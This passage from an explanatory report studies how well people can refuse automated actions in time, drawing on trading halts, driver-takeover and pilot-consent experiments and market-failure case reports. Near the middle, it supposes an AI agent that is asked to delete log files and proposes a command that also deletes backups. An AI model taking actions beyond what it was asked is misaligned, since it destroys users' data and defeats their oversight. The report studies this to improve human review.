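Other economists have asked whether a halt could prevent a market run, in which investors sell only because they expect others to sell. Draus and Van Achter adapted models of bank runs to study this. In their model, investors might suddenly need cash later in the day. Anyone who waits risks having to sell at the same time as everyone else, at a very low price, so it can make sense to sell now, before knowing whether they will need the cash. These early sales are wasteful if nobody ends up needing it.

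A circuit breaker limits how much investors can sell at once. Its effect depends on how tight the limit is and on how much investors expect to lose by waiting.

| Threshold | Expected loss from waiting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Very loose | Any | The halt never comes, and a run can still happen |
| Tight for the size of the price falls that selling causes | Small | Early selling doesn't cause a halt, but later selling would, so more people may sell early |
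| In between | Large | The halt blocks early selling, and people sell later only if they need cash |
| Very tight | Large | Halts stop trading both early and late |

The third row shows the best outcome, but the regulator can't always achieve it by picking the right threshold, because it also requires the right economic conditions.

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, asked how a regulator should set the threshold for a halt when it can't tell panicky sales from necessary ones. If many investors probably need cash now, the threshold should be loose so they can sell. If investors are fairly likely to need cash later, it should be tight, because many early sales are precautionary.

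A tight threshold increases selling when a future cash shortage is unlikely but possible. Selling early insures against the shortage, and the circuit breaker lowers the cost of that insurance by stopping trading before the price falls far. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits China's experience in January 2016, when a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold stopped trading on two of its first four days and regulators abolished it.

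The magnet effect makes it harder to choose a good threshold from past data. Suppose a regulator finds that 5% falls were acceptably rare in years without a circuit breaker, and sets the threshold there. The rule itself makes such falls more common, so trading will stop more often than the regulator expected.

### Triggers other than the price

Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, proposed triggering a halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In their model, investors' estimates of the chance of a halt affect the price. A price threshold produces a magnet effect and higher volatility before the halt. A volatility threshold reduces the extra volatility, although they present this only as a first step towards a better design.

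One likely advantage of a volatility threshold is that a steady fall would not cause a halt. If bad news lowers prices by 8% over six calm hours, a 7% price threshold stops trading even though buyers and sellers have had no trouble finding each other. With a volatility threshold, there would also be no fixed price limit that might make investors rush to sell before prices reach it.

But investors can also watch volatility rise. If they respond by selling quickly, they add to it and bring the halt closer, so the new trigger could have its own magnet effect. Subrahmanyam suggested in 1995 that halts could be partly random, which would make them harder to anticipate. A random rule, though, will sometimes halt trading in a healthy market or fail to halt it during a panic.

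Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also advises against relying on price alone. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that regulators should look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. He saw no obvious signs of this in the data from March 2020, when the US circuit breaker stopped trading four times, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He also recommends wider thresholds in countries where share prices normally move more. Madhavan's earlier proposal would similarly tie the trigger to trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices.

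Improving a circuit breaker's threshold or trigger helps little if investors can trade the same asset elsewhere. In a 1990 model that Draus and Van Achter describe, two markets trade the same asset but only one has a circuit breaker. When that market halts, orders move to the other and volatility rises. The remedy is a halt that covers both markets.

### Why trading firms race

Trading halts are meant to give people time to think. Some economists also want to slow down computers that compete over delays too short for a person to notice, because they think the competition wastes money.

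Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the speed race on how exchanges process orders. Most exchanges trade continuously, handling orders one at a time in order of arrival, so being first by a millionth of a second gives a trader the same priority as being first by an hour.

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares in an index fund at €100.00 each. A related contract on another exchange suddenly rises, and anyone who sees this knows the fund is now worth €100.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer, while four other firms try to buy at the old price. All five are equally fast, so each has a one-in-five chance of getting its message in first. The firm with the offer loses €50 four times out of five, an average of €40, even though it got the news as early as anyone else. Each of the others gains €10 on average.

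A firm would make such offers only if they paid at least as well as racing. To end up with the same €10 as a racer, the firm needs to earn an extra €50 from ordinary investors by charging a little more when it sells and paying a little less when it buys, so those investors pay for the whole race.

More competition doesn't solve this. If every firm gets faster, the old price disappears sooner, but it is still five cents too low when the news arrives, and the first firm still takes all the profit. A rival that made cheaper offers would lose the same races.

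No firm gains by dropping out of the race alone, either. Suppose a faster connection costs €6 for each of these price jumps. If none of the five firms buys it, each makes €10. A firm that buys it while the others don't wins every race and makes €44. Once all five have it, they are equally fast again and each makes €4. A firm that then gives it up makes nothing, so they all keep paying, although they would all be better off if nobody did. Other firms will also join as long as they can make a profit. With eight firms, the industry spends €48 on speed to compete for €50.

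### Auctions several times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. This is close to Madhavan's call auction, except that it would run all day instead of only in a crisis.

This weakens the incentive to be fast. Getting the news a ten-thousandth of a second before its rivals helps a firm only if the news comes in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, all the firms reach the same auction and have to compete on price. In the example, several firms want to buy shares worth €100.05 at €100.00, so they outbid each other until the price is about €100.05. The firm with the old offer sells at that price and loses almost nothing, so it no longer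 needs to charge ordinary investors for the risk.

There are several objections to switching to auctions. If only one exchange switched, investors who wanted to trade immediately could go elsewhere, so many exchanges might need to switch together. Firms would still want to send their orders at the last moment, when they know the most, though a small speed advantage would be worth far less than it is now. And an investor who needs to buy one asset and sell another at the same time could complete only one of the trades if the two auctions ended at different times.

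A deeper disagreement is whether spending on speed is wasted. Draus and Van Achter cite a 2011 model by Biais, Foucault and Moinas in which fast trading programs help investors find someone to trade with, but slower traders lose money to faster ones. If some of the money spent on speed pays for better matching, ending the race would lose some of that benefit. Supporters of auctions can reply that matching orders ten times a second is fast enough for nearly everyone, but how much investors would gain overall depends on how expensive the races are in real markets.

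An auction every tenth of a second would not give a person time to refuse anything. A longer interval could, but investors would face more risk while they waited. If a share's price typically moves by 3% over a trading day of six and a half hours, it moves by about 0.006% in a tenth of a second and 0.34% in five minutes. For someone selling €10,000 worth of shares, those moves amount to about 62 cents and €34.

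## Experiments: how well people object when they have only seconds

Some automated cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then sound an alarm for the driver to take over. Until then, the driver may read or watch a film. Researchers have timed thousands of people responding to these alarms, mostly in simulators. The time budget runs from the alarm until the car would hit an obstacle or reach the limit of its automation, so it works like a refusal window. The takeover time runs from the alarm until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, and is the response time.

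Takeover experiments make objecting look easier than it is for the clerk in the payment office. The driver hears an alarm and knows that something needs doing, but the clerk has to spot the fraudulent transfer without one. Experiments on pilots who had to find mistakes before approving a change are closer to her job.

### How fast drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used real cars. The 129 experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres.

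Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is the fairest way to see what slows people down.

| Condition | Change in the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with nothing else to do | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
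| A visual task that leaves the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
| An alarm, instead of only the danger itself | 0.58 seconds faster |
| The second takeover in an experiment, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alarm with sound or vibration, instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alarm each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is better supported and large, since drivers who had taken over once before did so a second faster. Approvers who rarely need to object don't get this practice. If the clerk sees her first fraud after a month of honest transfers, she is like a driver facing a first takeover, and probably worse off.

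Takeover times also varied more in the groups with longer averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the same researchers, warned in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest. They described collisions as the outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

The share of drivers who respond too late depends on the shape of the distribution of takeover times, as well as its average and spread. Suppose takeover times average three seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If they followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 4 drivers in 1,000 would need more than seven seconds. Real takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. On a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, about 21 in 1,000 would. If takeover times were log-normal, a designer who assumed a bell curve would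 expect about a fifth of the actual number of late drivers.

### More warning, slower responses

In the earlier model, the length of the refusal window doesn't affect how quickly the clerk works, but drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, where drivers had eight seconds or less before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. The average was 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations.

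In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton reviewed earlier experiments and found the same pattern. Drivers given three seconds of warning took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those given seven took over after 3.04. Four more seconds of warning left drivers only about two more seconds to spare. The figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

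Eriksson and Stanton then tested 26 drivers without any emergency. The drivers read a newspaper or monitored the automation while the simulated car travelled at 70 miles an hour, and every 30 to 45 seconds the car prompted them to take control or give it back. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), a press release on the study, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. Eriksson and Stanton objected that designers had come to rely on mean or median times, which leave out the slower drivers.

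A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over without time pressure may only be finishing an article, so the figure doesn't show how long she needed. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on the difference between how quickly drivers can take over and how quickly they are motivated to. Drivers probably take longer than they need when there is no hurry, but under time pressure they may act before they are ready. In a 2013 simulator study, drivers with five seconds to avoid a stationary object braked and steered more abruptly than drivers with seven. In a 2015 study, only a few drivers with two seconds of warning got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight did considerably better.

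This weakens the earlier formula for the best window. If the clerk slows down when she sees that she has 83 seconds instead of 40, some of the extra time is wasted. She may instead use it to read more carefully, which would make it worthwhile, but we can't tell which from how long she takes.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed time budget for taking back control suits every driver. Takeovers go better as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. For example, a car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could sound the alarm earlier. They describe these effects only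 qualitatively and don't specify how long is too long.

They also point out that real cars can give quite different results from simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Those drivers were probably watching the road and ready for trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a driver who is reading would take over.

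### Hands first, understanding later

Drivers can take over the car before they understand the traffic. In the 2013 simulator study, drivers looked up from what they were doing about half a second after the alarm and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about three seconds to check the mirrors.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how well people understood the traffic around a car without having them drive. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated videos from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on an overhead map of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast.

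Participants counted the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about seven seconds, and placed them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. In a follow-up analysis, mistakes about which lane a car was in stopped falling after three seconds. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested.

To check that these differences weren't due to some scenes being easier, Lu and colleagues showed two groups the same traffic up to the same moment, but one group started watching earlier. That group judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 scenes.

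Speed is harder to judge because a single look isn't enough. Some of the other cars' speeds differed from the participant's own by only 1.25 metres a second, which changes the distance between them by less than four metres in three seconds, but by 25 metres in twenty. The participants' eye movements fit this account. At first they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they mostly watched the road ahead. Lu and colleagues think people first work out where the cars are and only then follow individual ones.

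A warning has to be longer still if the danger is hidden. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a simulator study from 2016, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hazard that they had to anticipate. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

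The table puts these results on one timeline. They come from different experiments, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

| Time since the alarm or the start of the video | What a typical participant could do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Look up from another task |
| 1.5 seconds | Put both hands on the wheel |
| 3 seconds | Check the mirrors; say which lane each car is in |
| 7 seconds | Say how many cars there are |
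| 8 seconds | Spot a hidden pedestrian as well as someone who had been driving all along |
| 12 seconds | Place the cars about as accurately as with more time |
| 20 seconds or more | Judge which cars are faster or slower |
| Up to 20 or 40 seconds | Control the car as steadily as before |

A driver can therefore have her hands on the wheel many seconds before she knows whether the next lane is free. She may not need to know that to brake behind a stopped car. But she does need to know it to choose between braking and changing lanes, and gripping the wheel early doesn't help her choose.

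*Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, a 2025 study, gave drivers three or five seconds before they would hit the vehicle ahead. It used five seconds because earlier research had found that long enough for a successful takeover in most critical events, where success meant avoiding a crash. Lu and colleagues' participants, who had no crash to avoid, were still making substantial mistakes after seven seconds.

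Participants in their experiment had to reproduce everything, including cars that a driver could safely ignore, and they made no decisions. Real decisions could take longer, but a driver who only looks for a gap might find one sooner.

Participants were also poor judges of whether they had enough time. They said they had more time after longer videos, but those who felt they had enough time didn't do noticeably better than those who felt rushed. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate link. Even so, the result is a reason not to set a refusal window by asking approvers whether they feel hurried.

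### Pilots who approved mistakes

In principle, a consent rule gives the approver as long as she needs. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether such a rule protects people who are short of time. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots needed to notice before letting the automation carry out the clearance.

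In an earlier paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguished two kinds of conflict:

- In a **goal conflict**, the instruction itself is wrong. A controller might tell an aircraft at 8,000 feet to descend to 10,000, or clear it for something that breaks a regulation.
- In an **implementation conflict**, the instruction is fine, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. It may do less than she wanted, or more.

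The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter explain this by poor feedback from the automation and by the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. For example, a pilot who expects the aircraft to descend to 10,000 feet checks the display, finds that descent, and approves. If the automation will also drop a speed limit further along the route, she still sees everything she was looking for. To catch the extra change, she would have to search for something she has no reason to suspect. When the automation does too little, something she expects is missing, so she has a better chance of noticing.

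*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes a crash with the same kind of problem. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. To catch the mistake, the crew needed to check the number and also know what the autopilot would do with it.

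In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the doctoral dissertation behind this research, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, presumably because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to check the instruction. More surprisingly, low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves. If so, telling approvers to be sceptical would not be enough, because they would also need to know what the machine usually does.

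The experiment tested only consent, so it can't show whether an exception rule would have done worse. Pilots who look at a proposed action and see nothing wrong with it will let it through under either rule. A consent rule also doesn't give a pilot unlimited time during a descent, because she can't leave a clearance unanswered for long, even if the software allows it.

### When to object under an exception rule

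Under an exception rule, the approver must also decide when to step in. In the 1990s, planners proposed letting aircraft choose more of their own routes, with air traffic controllers intervening only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods tested this idea with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers after briefing them on the planned system's rules. They describe the result as a dilemma in the paper's subtitle.

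For example, suppose 100 pairs of aircraft are on converging courses, and the pilots will sort out 98 by themselves. If a controller steps in ten minutes ahead, she will prevent the two real conflicts but also redirect the other 98 pairs unnecessarily, and the airlines will object to losing their freedom to choose routes. If she waits until two minutes ahead, she can probably tell which two pairs need help, but she will have fewer ways to help them.

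She has ten minutes to refuse, but she spends eight of them finding out whether she should. In the window model, this is the same as raising *t*₀, the time before anybody could object. A consent rule would avoid this problem, but planners would consider an exception rule here because an aircraft in flight can't wait.

A long window may also give the approver nothing to notice. Olson points out that a crew can enter the wrong navigation data before leaving the gate and see no effect until the aircraft reaches the affected part of the route, many hours into the flight. The crew could correct the entry at any time before then, but nothing on board looks wrong. He adds that people often don't monitor a task well enough to detect problems once they have delegated it to automation. With automation, pilots make fewer errors by doing the wrong thing and more by failing to step in.

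These studies suggest that an exception rule works better when the system marks the exception. A car's alarm shows the driver when to act and gives a good reason to do so, and drivers then take over within a few seconds. Without an alarm, the approver must monitor everything, find the exception and justify interrupting. However, a danger that the software can't recognise won't set off the alarm.

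An approver can also object to the wrong thing if they don't know which system is responsible. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot kept commanding a climb. They could tell that something was working against them, but not that the autopilot was doing it by moving a different control surface. Pushing against the control column didn't switch the autopilot off. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

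### From drivers and pilots to other approvers

Most participants in these experiments knew they would be asked to take over. In *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025), researchers explained the takeover procedure beforehand, and a voice then told participants to take over eight times in one drive, each time with about seven seconds of warning. Participants kept their hands on the wheel throughout. *Highly automated driving*, another 2025 study, gave drivers eight seconds to take over, after a training drive. Researchers train participants and repeat takeovers because untrained participants might press the wrong button and a drive with one takeover yields little data. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that anticipation and practice both speed people up, so drivers who face their first takeover after months of uneventful commuting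 will probably be slower.

The clerk's work is even more monotonous, with 287 honest transfers for every fraudulent one. Experiments in which something goes wrong every few minutes, or even every 30 seconds, can't show how quickly she would notice the one fraudulent transfer in a morning.

The stakes were also simulated, which could distort the results in either direction. A driver who knows that she can't get hurt may respond more slowly. But she also loses nothing by taking over unnecessarily. A clerk who blocks a genuine payroll will have to explain herself, so real approvers may be more hesitant than the drivers in these studies.

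Braking also differs from judging a document. Most drivers have braked thousands of times, and braking is a sensible response to many dangers, whereas an approver who presses "stop" needs to have understood what she's stopping. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment on radiologists that is closer to this kind of work. When the radiologists saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second, they detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. Experts can evidently recognise a lot at a glance, but a very short window reduces detection most in the subtle cases, where a reviewer is most needed.

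This makes it risky to transfer a figure in seconds from one task to another. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* does this when it uses driving studies as part of its support for a proposed five-second minimum for weapons. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people placed the cars around them more accurately with 12 seconds than with three, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

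Approval prompts from AI agents seem more like the pilots' task than the drivers'. An agent pauses before a step, shows what it proposes to do and waits for a yes. Luo and Leon-Garcia note that such agents choose their actions while they run, including some that developers can't easily anticipate. Users must find them even harder to anticipate, and Olson and Sarter gave the pilots' difficulty in predicting the automation as one explanation for what they missed.

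If agents' users make the same mistakes as the pilots, they will be worst at noticing when an agent does more than they asked. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's log files, and it proposes a command that also deletes the folder's backups. The user looks for the log files, finds them and approves. A longer pause would give her more time, but she would still be looking only for the log files. She would be more likely to refuse if the prompt listed everything the command would delete, starting with the items she hadn't mentioned.

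## Case reports: market failures faster than their supervisors

Nobody can refuse a single trade between two computers, but three market failures that regulators have reconstructed in detail lasted 14 to 45 minutes, long enough for a person to read a screen, think and stop the machine. In two of them, warnings appeared before the first bad trade. Regulators reconstruct only a few large events this closely, so these cases show how people miss their chance to refuse but not how often they do.

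### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. Their staffs published a joint reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), nearly five months after the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the summary, which gives the sequence of events.

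The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract fixes the price of a later purchase or sale, so investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the market. By 2:30 p.m., investors were worried about Greece's debts and the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Buyers were already scarce, and the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

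At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

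Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold a position for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. If two such firms trade the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute, volume rises by 10,000, and a program set to sell 9% of trading volume sells 900 more, even though no new buyer has appeared.

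| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange, CME, pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
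| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

### Five seconds without trades

CME's software paused the E-mini automatically to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM 2011).

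Just before the pause, buyers had little reason to step in. High-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of the volume in those 14 seconds, and the whole market was trading roughly 3,900 contracts a second. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, about a quarter of a second of trading at that pace. Anyone who placed a new buy order could expect it to be filled immediately and the price to keep falling.

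During the pause, buy orders could build up without being filled. A trading firm's computer could add an order, see whether others did the same, and withdraw it if they didn't. This is close to the benefit that Greenwald and Stein expected from a halt, except that computers probably did nearly all the reacting. A trader might have sent an order she had already prepared, but she could not have found out in five seconds why the market had fallen. The regulators' staff wrote that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters, but a pause this short mostly helps the algorithms.

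The timing makes it plausible that the pause stopped the fall. The E-mini dropped 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause and began to recover shortly afterwards, and the fund that tracks the same index recovered after the E-mini did. Staff slides from May 2010 (SEC and CFTC, 2010) also place the start of the rebound at the pause. According to committee minutes (SEC and CFTC, 2010), CME's Donohue, describing his own exchange's product, told a meeting the next month that the pause was partly responsible for the recovery.

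But a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The software stops trading only after an extreme fall, when the price has probably dropped below what many investors think the market is worth. Some of them would soon have started buying, so the price might have turned at 2:45:40 even without the pause. To separate the effect of the pause from an ordinary rebound, researchers need many similar falls, some with a pause and some without.

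### The buyers who stopped to think

While the E-mini recovered, hundreds of individual shares collapsed. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set limits, so that traders and risk managers could review what was happening. At about 2:45 p.m., many of these systems stopped at once.

The people in charge then had to decide whether to start them again. They told the regulators' staff that they had considered:

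- whether the price moves were real or came from faulty data;
- how the moves affected their profits and their limits on risk;
- whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with one half of a two-part deal;
- whether their computers could cope with the volume.

Some firms feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many offered to trade fewer shares or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could follow only some of their usual shares.

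These firms gave their staff time to refuse, but everyone else kept trading. An exchange that pauses a market stops buyers and sellers together, but when a firm pauses only its own system, its buy orders disappear while other people's sell orders keep arriving. Suppose an investor has a stop-loss order to sell a $40 share at the best available price if it falls to $36. If every serious buyer has left, the share may sell for one cent.

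Market makers, firms that must quote prices at all times, often met this duty with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 300 securities traded at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some at a cent and others at $100,000. There were over 20,000 such trades, many of them from ordinary investors' orders. They were a small part of the afternoon's business, since over 98% of all shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

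Prices returned to normal after people had spent about 15 minutes checking their data and systems. That is a realistic response time for an unfamiliar problem, and it is 180 times as long as CME's pause. No market-wide circuit breaker was triggered that day, so firms had no common halt in which to make these checks.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled trades whose prices were off by at least 60%. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. Cancelling trades afterwards can replace a refusal window, but firms may be less willing to buy during a crash if they expect some trades to be cancelled. The staff concluded that uncertainty over which trades would stand had affected firms' willingness to trade.

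### A large order or fast machines

People still argue over whether sudden price falls come from large orders by ordinary investors or from the computers that trade against them. The staff's figures for 6 May support both sides.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., longer-term sellers sold a net total of over 80,000 E-minis, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000, leaving a gap of 30,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the whole gap. High-frequency traders never held more than a few thousand contracts, and their net sales between 2:41 and 2:44 were about 2,000, so by these numbers the large order mattered much more than their trading did.

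But by 2:45 the program had sold less than half of its 75,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average pace, while the price was rising. Its selling did not push the market down when other firms were willing to buy. This suggests that the crash depended on buyers disappearing, partly because fast firms had reached the most they were willing to hold.

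The two explanations overlap because the seller was an ordinary investor using an automated program. Someone at the fund could presumably have cancelled the program during those 20 minutes, but a price limit set beforehand would have acted faster. The company had used programs that took account of price in its earlier sale.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The account below comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

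The fault was in a router, a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with code for the New York Stock Exchange's new trading programme, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. It installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged rollout probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August. That morning, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept sending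 orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

Knight's computers detected part of the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, they sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and employees didn't usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

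After the opening, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or about 1,500 trades a second. Senior employees saw a large position building up, but it was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts, so someone had to be watching it. It also didn't show the limits for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy.

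The account had a $2 million limit. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router, so reaching it didn't stop the trading. One of Knight's trading groups did have strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded profit and loss limits.

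The router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still there, so those servers began making the same mistake as the eighth. The technicians had about 45 minutes, but they used the time to try to repair the program while it was running.

Disconnecting Knight's router first would have been much safer. The router handled about 1% of US share trading, so stopping it would have delayed some customers' orders but left the rest of the market running. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance it needed on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the total loss to roughly $50 million, if the losses built up evenly.

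The delay also hurt other investors. Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume in 37 companies' shares, and the price of each moved by more than 10%.

Knight had already had a different kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to offer prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't ask whether other systems might also send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first brought under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

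### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's staff never approved the faulty orders, but a trader at Citigroup's London trading company approved one twice. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explain why the company's two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across the shares of 349 companies.

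The trader did check the total. The screen had a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had similar trouble with displays, but here the display also showed a number that wrongly suggested the order was correct.

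At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, so reading them all would have meant going through about 40 screens. The warnings were of two kinds:

- **Hard blocks**, 65 of them, cancelled parts of the order, and the trader couldn't override them.
- **Soft blocks**, the other 646, let the trader go ahead anyway.

The most useful soft block applied to orders worth over $100 million in total. It went off, but because it had no price data, its warning showed only that the software couldn't find the total, and this warning was at the bottom of the list.

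The trader could cancel the whole order or override every soft warning with one click, and chose to override. The hard blocks removed $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up for final confirmation, which showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trading program began receiving the orders at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both pop-ups in at most 40 seconds. Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes.

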